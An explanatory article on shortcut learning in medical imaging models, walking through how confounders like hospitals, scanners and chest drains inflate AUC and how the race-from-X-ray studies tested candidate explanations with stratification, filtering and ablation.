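# Finding the image features behind unexpected capabilities in medical imaging models

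## What is a shortcut feature, and when is a model's capability unexpected?

Medical imaging models take in a picture of the body, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan or a photograph of the retina, and predict something about the patient. Most of these predictions are ones a specialist could also make from the same picture, for instance that fluid has collected around a lung, but a few are not. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that can usually tell a man's eye from a woman's in a photograph, which retina specialists cannot readily do. In both cases the model works,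 but nobody can simply point to the image feature that makes it work. The methods for finding such a feature all start from how a model comes to depend on one feature of an image and not on another.

### How a classifier settles on a feature

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how a deep neural network turns a scan into a prediction. The pixels pass through a series of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. The numbers in the second-to-last layer are the model's features. None of these numbers comes with a meaning such as "rib" or "heart size". The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability, such as 0.8 for disease.

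Training sets the weights in every layer. Developers supply many thousands of images, each with its correct label, and an algorithm gradually changes the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. Under the most common loss, cross-entropy, the penalty for one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. Usually the only data used in this calculation are the pixels and the label.

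Suppose every training image of a collapsed lung also shows a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out, and no other image shows one. A model that detects the tube gives the same answers as a model that detects the collapse and receives the same penalty, so the training data don't favor either. The tube is then a shortcut feature, meaning an image feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the sign of disease that the developers meant the model to learn. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists chest drains as a stand-in for collapsed lung among the documented cases, along with scanner identity as a stand-in for hip fracture.

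The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many odd failures of neural networks that researchers had described under different names are symptoms of this one problem. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once position no longer matched the category, because it used the objects' positions, not their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller.

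The network relied on position rather than shape partly because of its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a type common in image work, could not have taken this shortcut, because its design keeps it from using position in that way. The loss function also played a part, since cross-entropy does little to push a network to keep learning once it has found one simple feature that predicts the label. More data of the same kind would not reliably fix this, because a larger dataset usually repeats the same coincidences.

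Their medical case is a network for detecting pneumonia. It scored well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training images and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token that appeared on the scan, and pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others. The hospital is a confounder here, a variable linked to both the label and the image's appearance, so it can produce the model's accuracy by itself. The token is the shortcut feature, the visible trace of the confounder in the image. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw such cases as a causal graph, with arrows from the confounder to two traits, say a disease and some other property of the patient, and from both traits to the image. A model that predicts the disease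 from the other property relies on a correlation that can weaken or reverse in the next set of patients.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

The usual measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a model might give two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

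An AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that ranks patients by a metal token can reach the same AUC as one that ranks them by the state of their lungs, so it matters where the test images come from. In internal validation, researchers test the model on images held back from the training dataset, so any coincidence in that dataset is also present in the test. External validation, which uses data from a different source, is rare. Fewer than 4 percent of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals do it, according to Marconi and Cabitza (2025).

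*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, shows how much testing a model on data from a new source can reveal. Its models for predicting age and sex stayed accurate at other institutions. Its model for predicting race was weaker to begin with and did not generalize well, and further experiments suggested that it had relied on known confounders.

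Passing an external test is weaker evidence than failing one, though. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. A rule that relies on chest drains might never fail this way, because doctors everywhere put drains into patients with collapsed lungs. External validation exposes a shortcut feature only if the feature's link with the label differs between the training data and the external data.

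### When a capability is unexpected

A capability is unexpected when a model can predict something well from images, but experts cannot and know of no visible sign of it. People often assume that experts cannot make the prediction, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They asked three radiologists with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging to identify sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays balanced by those traits. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. On the same images, a small classifier using features from CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, reached an AUC of 0.92 for female sex and 0.78 for Black race.

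It is therefore surprising that a model can identify race from a chest X-ray, but not very surprising that it can identify sex. However, the radiologists had never practised identifying race, so the result shows that experts cannot do it now but doesn't show that nobody could learn to.

Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour. The apparent colour discrimination was unexpected because the rat's retina can support only crude colour vision, and it disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. Geirhos and colleagues use cases like this to caution against crediting a neural network with anything more impressive than a shortcut when a shortcut is an adequate explanation.

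The rule is harder to apply to race or sex than to pneumonia. A radiologist can describe what pneumonia looks like, so researchers can check whether a model depends on that or on something else. Because nobody can say what race should look like on an X-ray, there is no intended feature to check for, and the investigator has to work through the candidate features.

### Four kinds of explanation

The candidates fall into four kinds: real anatomy that experts had not noticed, how the image was taken or processed, how patients entered the dataset, and label information that leaked into the image.

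The most interesting possibility, and a plausible one, is that the model uses anatomy that clinicians have not noticed. Hearts change with age and differ between the sexes in ways that ultrasound can show, but clinicians do not routinely use ultrasound to judge a patient's age. A model that does so is using real anatomical differences that clinicians had little reason to look for. For other traits, such differences may exist but not yet be described in any textbook.

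The second kind concerns acquisition parameters, the technical settings of an image such as scanner model, view, tube voltage, exposure and later processing. These often depend on who the patient is. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from a Boston hospital in which 60.5 percent of the frontal chest X-rays are portable. Staff take portable X-rays at the bedside, often because the patient is too ill to go to the imaging room. The look of a portable X-ray is therefore a hint about the patient's health and anything correlated with it.

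The choice of patients or images can create a shortcut even when every image comes from the same machine. Glocker and colleagues report that in CheXpert, a public chest X-ray collection from Stanford, Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than Asian and White patients. A network that could detect only age would therefore predict race better than chance in that dataset. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* proposes that radiologists' judgement shaped which of the many slices in each MRI scan went into the dataset. In its experiments, models classified the tumours with high accuracy without any information about the tumours themselves.

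In a leak, a mark appears on the image because of the label or somebody's knowledge of it. The chest drain is one example, since it is inserted after the diagnosis. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) mentions text markers on X-rays and the ink that surgeons draw on skin around a lesion. Leaks of this sort are usually visible to anyone who looks for them, which makes them the easiest of the four kinds to rule out.

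The boundaries between these explanations are not sharp. The brain tumour slices are a selection effect, but a radiologist's knowledge of the tumour seems to have produced it, so it is close to a leak. Several explanations can also apply at once, since a model can combine a little real anatomy with a little scanner information, and its AUC will not show how much each contributes.

### Families of detection method

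Researchers have developed most of their tools for diagnostic models that may be relying on shortcuts, a problem often called the "Clever Hans effect". The name comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression.

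*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* is the broadest survey for medicine, a scoping review that maps the literature without pooling its results. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. They sort detection methods into data-centric, model-centric, and uncertainty and bias-based approaches. They found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging do not report or test for shortcut learning, so a high AUC in a published paper usually comes without a check for shortcuts.

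Data-centric methods examine the patients and the images. A researcher may check which recorded variables correlate with the label, or may use stratification, which means measuring performance separately within groups that share a value of a suspected confounder. If a model still recognises race among patients of the same age, age alone cannot explain its performance. Pathak and colleagues note that stratification needs group labels and works best with large samples. It also cannot detect confounders that nobody recorded.

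Model-centric methods examine the trained network. Attribution maps are heat maps that score each image region by its contribution to the model's output. In ablation, the researcher removes one kind of information from the images, such as a region or the fine detail, and measures how far performance falls. Test-time ablation alters the images only when a finished model is tested. A drop in performance suggests that the model depends on the removed information, but it may also occur because the altered images look unnatural. Retrained ablation trains a new model on the altered images. It shows whether enough information remains for the task, but the new model may have found a feature that the old one never used.

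Another model-centric tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's features to see whether they contain a given trait. Yang and colleagues used one to read sex and race from CheXzero. If a probe succeeds, the trait is encoded, but the model uses the trait only if it changes the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues explain why a trait can be encoded without being used. For example, a model might have two features, *a* and *b*, with a disease score of *a* + *b*, while *a* − *b* reveals the patient's sex. A probe can recover sex from the two features, but if *a* + *b* carries no information about sex, then sex plays no part in the diagnosis.

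Kim and colleagues compared how well probes could read a trait from a model's features with how much subtracting that trait lowered the model's performance. Probes read sex from the features of six models with an average AUC of 0.942, yet subtracting sex lowered the AUC for ten chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but subtracting it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.018. The subtraction removed only the simplest, linear trace of each trait. A more flexible probe could still recover sex afterwards with an AUC of 0.97, so the small drop for sex does not prove that the models don't use it.

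Detection methods can also raise false alarms. Cajas and colleagues gathered more than twenty methods into one software package and ran twelve of them on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Three of the twelve reported a shortcut every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms.

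## How did researchers test why models can read race from X-rays?

Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's race in an X-ray, and used most of their experiments to try to find out how. They listed possible explanations, such as body weight, disease, bone density, image quality and marks left by the hospital, and devised at least one test for each. No test identified the responsible feature, though several narrowed down what it could be.

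In July 2021 the team posted a preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), with a long supplement of detailed results. Judy Gichoya, who led the study, says in Emory University School of Medicine's *reading race* that the team released its code at the same time to see whether others could spot something it had missed. The peer-reviewed article followed in May 2022. It included experiments that the team added during review, according to Ridley's *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI* (2022).

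### Data, labels and baseline performance

The researchers used nine datasets. The three largest together contain about 680,000 chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). The others contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand.

Every experiment used patients' self-reported race as the label. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. They note that people differ more genetically within races than between them. The label therefore does not correspond to any single physical trait. A feature that predicts it could be anatomical, or it could reflect how people live or how hospitals treat them.

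The study covers only Asian, Black and White patients. The team left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded that identity in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few. Some of the remaining groups are also small, with only 23 Black patients in one of the CT test sets.

For the chest X-rays, the researchers took standard networks that had already learned to classify everyday photographs and trained them further on X-rays labelled with race. Each AUC measures how well a network separates one racial group from the others. The article's abstract reports AUCs under external validation of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammograms. These ranges include some internal tests, however, and the detailed results separate the two:

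| Images | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram, whole study | 0.81 | none |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91–0.92 | none |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 (the article gives both) | none |

The chest X-ray result is the strongest because every network trained at one of the three institutions also worked at the other two. A metal token or text marker specific to one hospital could not explain this result. For CT, the network scored each slice separately, and averaging the scores raised the external AUCs from 0.80 and 0.83 to 0.87 and 0.90. The mammogram result comes from Emory alone, so it is weak evidence that the feature exists elsewhere.

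Networks can also learn to encode race without being trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues trained one network to detect diseases in MIMIC-CXR and another to recognise individual patients. They then trained a probe (a new last layer) on each network's features to predict race. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.86 with the disease network and 0.83 with the patient-recognition network. Both networks therefore encoded race, whether or not they used it.

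### Could a patient characteristic explain it?

Many patient characteristics differ on average between racial groups, and some are visible on an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues tested several such confounders in two ways. They predicted race from the confounder alone, and they checked whether the image model could still predict race when they held the confounder constant or removed its traces from the image. The results within age groups, sexes and breast density grades come from the preprint.

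| Suspected explanation | AUC from this alone | AUC of the image model with it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within BMI groups |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.76–0.84 within density grades |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | not tested |
| Disease labels | at most 0.61 | 0.91–0.95 on X-rays with no finding |
| Bone brightness | not tested | 0.96 and 0.94 with bright pixels clipped |
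| Age | not tested | 0.85–0.96 within age groups |
| Sex | not tested | 0.91–0.95 within each sex |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 | not tested |

BMI, a person's weight divided by the square of their height, barely predicted race in CheXpert. Hospitals might record BMI more often for some groups than for others, so the team also tested whether having a BMI on file predicted race, but the AUC was only 0.52. They then stratified patients by BMI. At Emory, they tested one trained network separately on underweight, normal, overweight and obese patients, which gave the AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 in the table. In MIMIC-CXR, they trained and tested within each of the four groups, and Banerjee and colleagues report AUCs of 0.89 to 0.98. The 0.98 is very unreliable because it is for underweight Asian patients, and the test set had only eight examples from that group.

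These tests rule out BMI more convincingly than they rule out body shape. Two people with the same BMI can carry their fat and muscle in different places, and a chest X-ray shows some of that difference.

The disease tests have a similar weakness. The team tried to predict race from 14 labels per X-ray, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Software extracts these labels from radiologists' reports, and they show only whether a finding is present, not its severity or location. In a better test, the researchers trained a network on 35,307 X-rays labelled "no finding" and tested it on 18,362 others with the same label. It recognised race about as well as a network trained on the whole dataset, so visible signs of the labelled diseases cannot be the main explanation.

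#### The control that lowered performance

One experiment did cut performance substantially. When the team trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC for Black patients fell to 0.75. The article reports this number in a summary table but does not discuss it in the text, even where it concludes that disease labels did not cause the high AUCs. The preprint does not include the experiment, which may be one of those the team added during peer review.

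Performance did not drop on X-rays with no finding, as it should have if differences in disease explained most of the capability. Loss of training data is a more likely cause of the drop. Researchers usually equalise disease distributions by discarding images until the groups match, and only 3.6 percent of patients in MIMIC-CXR are Asian, so matching all three groups could remove most of the dataset. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by training a network on a random sample of the same size without equalising the diseases. If that network also reached only 0.75, the smaller sample would explain the drop.

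#### Bone density and accumulated hardship

Bone was a plausible source of the signal because it is prominent on X-rays. MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* explains that thicker bone looks whiter and that Black people have higher bone mineral density on average, so a network might infer race from the whiteness of the bones.

To test this, the researchers clipped every image at 60 percent brightness, which removes differences among the brightest pixels. On a scale from 0 to 100, pixels of 70 and 90 both become 60, while a pixel of 40 stays at 40. Networks trained on the clipped images still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 in CheXpert. The average brightness of different tissues predicted race no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50.

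Clipping can leave bone visible. The outline of a rib remains as long as the tissue beside it is darker than the brightness limit, and thin bone may never reach that limit. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to check how much bone remained in the images. Their result counts against the whiteness of dense bone as the explanation, but the shape, thickness or internal texture of bones could still contribute.

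The team also considered whether racism and poverty might damage the body in ways that a network could detect. If such damage builds up over a lifetime, race should be easier to recognise in older patients. Banerjee and colleagues found no such trend. For Black patients the AUC was 0.95 under the age of 20, 0.94 between 40 and 60, and 0.93 above 80. The lowest AUC in any age group was 0.85, for Asian patients under 20, but that test had only 20 images. The flat pattern is evidence against slowly accumulating damage, but not against differences that arise early in life and persist.

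#### Many weak signals

The researchers also tested whether age, sex, disease and body build could together explain the result, even if none did alone. They used these characteristics to predict race with three kinds of statistical model, two of which can capture complicated interactions between variables. The best model reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the image models on the same Emory data.

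Gichoya and colleagues still accept that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible. A rough estimate of how many weak signals this would take assumes that each signal follows a bell curve of the same width in two racial groups, and that the signals are independent within each group. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is then √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The disease labels' AUC of 0.61 corresponds to a distance of 0.40, and an AUC of 0.97 to a distance of 2.66. The squares of the distances add up when a model combines independent signals, so it would take about 45 signals as informative as the disease labels to reach 0.97.

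Hospitals do not record 45 independent characteristics of that kind, but an X-ray might show them. A few stronger, unrecorded features would have the same effect. Tests that use only patient records cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so the team also altered the images.

### Filtering out coarse or fine detail

An X-ray contains large shapes, such as the heart and lungs, and fine detail, such as the texture of bone and the grain of the image. If the network recognised race only from fine detail, it should lose that ability when the fine detail is removed. Removing the large shapes should have the same effect if the network relied on them.

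Frequency filters make this separation. Any digital image is a sum of wave patterns, which look like light and dark stripes at various angles. Wide stripes have a low frequency and form the large shapes, while narrow stripes have a high frequency and form the fine detail. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps the high ones.

For example, a row of eight pixels with the values 10, 12, 10, 12, 30, 32, 30, 32 has a large step in the middle and a fine alternating pattern throughout. Averaging the pixels in pairs is a simple low-pass filter. Subtracting the averages from the original row leaves the high-pass version.

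| Row | Pixel values | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 12, 10, 12, 30, 32, 30, 32 | step and fine pattern |
| Averages (low-pass) | 11, 11, 11, 11, 31, 31, 31, 31 | step only |
| Remainder (high-pass) | −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | fine pattern only |

Adding the two filtered rows together gives back the original. The separation is perfect here because the step falls exactly between two pairs. Real images separate less cleanly because a sharp edge contains many frequencies. A high-pass filter therefore removes the broad shading of a rib or a heart but can leave a thin outline.

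Gichoya and colleagues filtered the images in MIMIC-CXR in three steps:

1. They applied a Fourier transform, which converts an image into a map of its waves. The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map and the highest are towards the edges.
2. They set part of the map to zero. The low-pass filter erased everything outside a central circle, and the high-pass filter erased everything inside it. A band-pass filter kept only a ring between two circles, while a notch filter erased the ring and kept the rest.
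3. They reversed the transform to turn the remaining waves back into an image.

The team then ran retrained ablations, training new networks on the filtered images. With the low-pass filter, performance stayed high until the circle's diameter shrank to about 10, when the images were badly degraded. With the high-pass filter, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that these images were X-rays.

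The band-pass results are even more informative, because each network saw only a narrow range of frequencies. Banerjee and colleagues give the AUCs for White patients:

| Ring of frequencies kept | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 |

A network of the same type reached an AUC of 0.94 on unaltered images, so each ring contains much, but not all, of the information. The notch filter results led to the same conclusion. Removing any one of these narrow rings left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91, and removing everything between 10 and 150 still left 0.82.

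The experiments rule out any explanation that exists only at one level of detail. A particular scanner's fine grain, for example, could not account for the low-pass results, nor could a difference in overall shading account for the high-pass results. But the experiments don't show that there are many separate signs of race, one for each level of detail. A single structure with sharp edges, such as the outline of the shoulders, appears at many frequencies, and a new network could learn to recognise it from any of them.

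### Shrinking, blurring and adding noise

The team also reduced the resolution of the images, in case the necessary information was only available in sharp ones. They trained a new network at each of twelve sizes. For Black patients, Banerjee and colleagues report these AUCs at eight of them:

| Image size in pixels | AUC |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.63 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.68 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.72 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.79 |
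| 80 × 80 | 0.92 |
| 160 × 160 | 0.96 |
| 320 × 320 | 0.97 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.98 |

A 4 × 4 image has only sixteen grey pixels, and no one would recognise it as a chest. Surprisingly, models can still predict race from it, but the AUC of 0.63 is only slightly better than the 0.61 from disease labels. The pixels could reveal roughly how wide the body is and where it is in the frame, and weak correlations between race and build or positioning might be enough to produce this result. Most of the capability appears between 16 × 16 and 160 × 160 pixels, where ribs, the heart and the outline of the body become recognisable. Increasing the resolution above 160 × 160 adds little.

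For noise and blur, the researchers used test-time ablation, adding each to the test images of a network trained on clean ones. Its AUCs fell from 0.93 or 0.94 to 0.74–0.80 with noise and 0.64–0.72 with blur. Those figures appear in the text of both versions, but a table in the preprint's supplement lists lower ranges of 0.64–0.72 for noise and 0.59–0.64 for blur.

The damage was considerable on either set of numbers, so it is surprising that Gichoya and colleagues conclude that adding noise did not reduce the ability to detect race. Emory likewise reported that fuzzy images made no significant difference. The filter experiments support a narrower claim, that blurred images can contain enough information to recognise race even when a network trained only on sharp images fails to find it. Blurring is a kind of low-pass filtering, and networks trained on low-pass images did well. Blur might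 well confuse an existing model, but a developer could not rely on it to hide race from a new one trained on blurred images.

### Looking for the responsible region

The team first used attribution maps to look for a part of the X-ray that revealed race, which would have been a large step towards an explanation. Five radiologists saw no consistent pattern in a random selection of the maps. Covering the regions the maps highlighted lowered the AUC for MIMIC-CXR, but Banerjee and colleagues still list values of 0.79 to 0.88. The published article reports only that AUCs stayed at or above 0.67. For CT scans, the network performed about equally well on slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest.

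Next, the researchers used software to outline the lungs and tested a trained network on images that showed either the lungs alone or everything else. The AUCs were 0.68 to 0.74 for the lungs and 0.85 to 0.87 for the rest, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for complete images. More of the usable information seems to be outside the lungs, where the bones, heart, muscle and fat are. However, this was another test-time ablation, so AUCs may have dropped partly because the altered images looked strange.

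The most systematic search divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid. In one version of the experiment, the team blacked out a single square and trained a new network on what was left. The AUC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. In the other version, they enlarged one square to full size and trained a network on that square alone:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
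| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was in most cases enough for almost the same performance as the entire image. That fairly describes the top row of squares, which typically contains the base of the neck, the shoulders and the upper ribs. It overstates performance for the middle row, where the AUC is about 0.10 lower than with eight of the nine squares, and it does not apply to the bottom row.

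The grid does rule out one simple kind of shortcut feature, a text or metal marker in a corner of the X-ray. Networks given only the top centre square or only the middle square worked well, though neither square includes the corners. The differences between the squares' results also suggest that the upper chest contains more information about race than the upper abdomen does, although the article concludes that no region consistently informed the decisions.

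### Equipment and hospital practice

A network might also predict race by recognising the scanner or hospital rather than features of the patient. To test this, the team trained networks on chest X-rays and mammograms from a single type of equipment, and on images from a single hospital location. The article describes performance as robust in both cases but gives no AUCs in its text. The team also tried digitised X-rays from the CheXphoto dataset. Performance was worse than on the original digital images from CheXpert but still better than chance.

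Restricting the data to one type of machine removes differences between machines, but staff within one hospital can still use different exposures, position patients differently and choose between portable and fixed units. Gichoya and colleagues argue that in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert all patients went through the same process in the same locations, "presumably independently of race". This is an assumption, and the large share of portable X-rays in MIMIC-CXR shows that the process was not the same for everyone.

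Later work has put more weight on non-biological confounders. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to them, and *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a similar view for heart ultrasounds.

### An earlier study that found much less

Not every attempt to predict race from X-rays has succeeded. Banerjee and colleagues mention a model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that could not identify patients' race. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) conflicts more directly with the finding that models can read race. The paper's model for distinguishing Black patients from all others reached an AUC of only 0.66, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.79.

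Jabbour and colleagues used data from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a hospital in Michigan. Their method worked well for sex (AUC 0.96) and for a BMI of 30 or more (AUC 0.91), but less well for race. Age alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.61, so they suspected that their network was mostly picking up correlations between race and other attributes.

Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method caused the discrepancy. They say the Michigan team first trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only its final layers to the new task. Features the network had learned for other labels may have been poorly suited to identifying race. However, Gichoya and colleagues' own preprint contains evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Its probe on the disease-detection network also adjusted only the last layer, and it reached 0.86 for Black patients.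 The method might therefore explain a fall from 0.97 to 0.86, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.66.

Sample size may also help explain the Michigan network's low AUC. Only 9 percent of the Michigan patients were Black, roughly 75 in the training data and 23 in the test data. A small test set makes the AUC imprecise, but even the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.79, is far below the results from the larger datasets. A small training set could do more harm, because a network may need many examples to learn a subtle feature. The hand X-ray network reached an AUC of at least 0.87 with images from just 691 patients, but almost half of those patients were Black, which gave it about three times as many Black patients to learn from as the Michigan network had.

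The Michigan patients were also much sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. Medical devices and fluid in the lungs may have obscured features that are visible in other patients. Gichoya and colleagues did not have access to the Michigan data, and the Michigan team did not test race prediction on the public datasets, so neither group could separate these explanations. Training a network on about 800 patients from MIMIC-CXR, 75 of them Black, would show how much of the gap is due to sample size. Repeating this with only patients in respiratory failure would show how much is due to how sick the patients were.

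## How can hospital, scanner and patient differences be ruled out?

Confounder analysis tests whether a variable such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age could produce a model's accuracy by itself. Gichoya and colleagues did this when they controlled for BMI and disease. An investigator can predict the label from the confounder alone, stratify the patients, match or resample them, or test the model on hospitals that supplied no training data. An investigator can also run a negative control by training a model to predict an outcome that the image cannot plausibly show and measuring how well it does.

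### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose hospital A has 80 sick and 20 healthy patients, while hospital B has 10 sick and 90 healthy ones. A model can identify which hospital an X-ray came from but cannot detect the disease. It gives every patient at hospital A a score of 0.8 and every patient at hospital B a score of 0.1, the shares of sick patients at the two hospitals.

The AUC compares each of the 90 sick patients with each of the 110 healthy ones, making 9,900 pairs. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

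| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 7,200 | correct | 7,200 |
| A | A | 1,600 | tie | 800 |
| B | B | 900 | tie | 450 |
| B | A | 200 | wrong | 0 |

The credit adds up to 8,450, so the pooled AUC is 8,450/9,900, or 0.85. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would think the model detected the disease fairly well, and testing it on more patients from the same two hospitals would not correct the mistake.

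### Predicting the label from the confounder alone

The easiest check is to predict the diagnosis without the image, using only information such as the patient's hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) applies this check to the pneumonia network that could recognise hospitals by a metal token. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH test patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, compared with 0.931 for the network trained on images from both hospitals.

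The gap in pneumonia rates was partly real, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable images of inpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports marked an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

A confounder can help an image model only if the model can detect it in the image, so Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95 percent of NIH X-rays and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai X-rays. Cropping out the metal token would not have hidden the source, because when the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty.

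Hospital routines can predict a diagnosis even within one health system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3 percent showed a fracture. Their image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. Models could also predict much of this hospital information from the X-rays, with AUCs of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for order priority.

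A low AUC from the confounder alone, such as 0.55 for predicting race from BMI, is good evidence that the recorded variable does not fully explain the model's performance. A high AUC shows that a model could have used the confounder, but not that it did.

### Measuring performance within groups

Stratification tests the model itself. In the two-hospital example it exposes the problem at once, because the AUC drops from 0.85 to 0.50. The pneumonia network lost much of its apparent ability too, but not all of it:

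| Training data | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at the NIH | AUC on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai only | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| NIH only | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

Training on both hospitals barely changed how well the network detected pneumonia at either one. Nearly all of the improvement in AUC to 0.93 came from comparing patients at different hospitals, where identifying the hospital helps a great deal. The network's AUC of 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays was in line with its performance inside each training hospital, so the drop from 0.93 doesn't show that it failed to generalise.

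An AUC of 0.81 within one hospital can still reflect confounding if the hospital contains groups of patients that differ from each other. Suppose the 100 patients at hospital A come from two departments. Intensive care has 56 sick patients and 4 healthy ones, and the outpatient clinic has 24 sick and 16 healthy. A model that recognises only the department gets an AUC of 0.75 within hospital A. An investigator who had recorded the hospital but not the department would wrongly conclude that the model could detect the disease.

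Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without a single error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent), so a network could use the department to help predict pneumonia. But this could have explained very little of its performance, because about 93 percent of these X-rays came from the wards, and ranking patients by department would give an AUC of only about 0.51.

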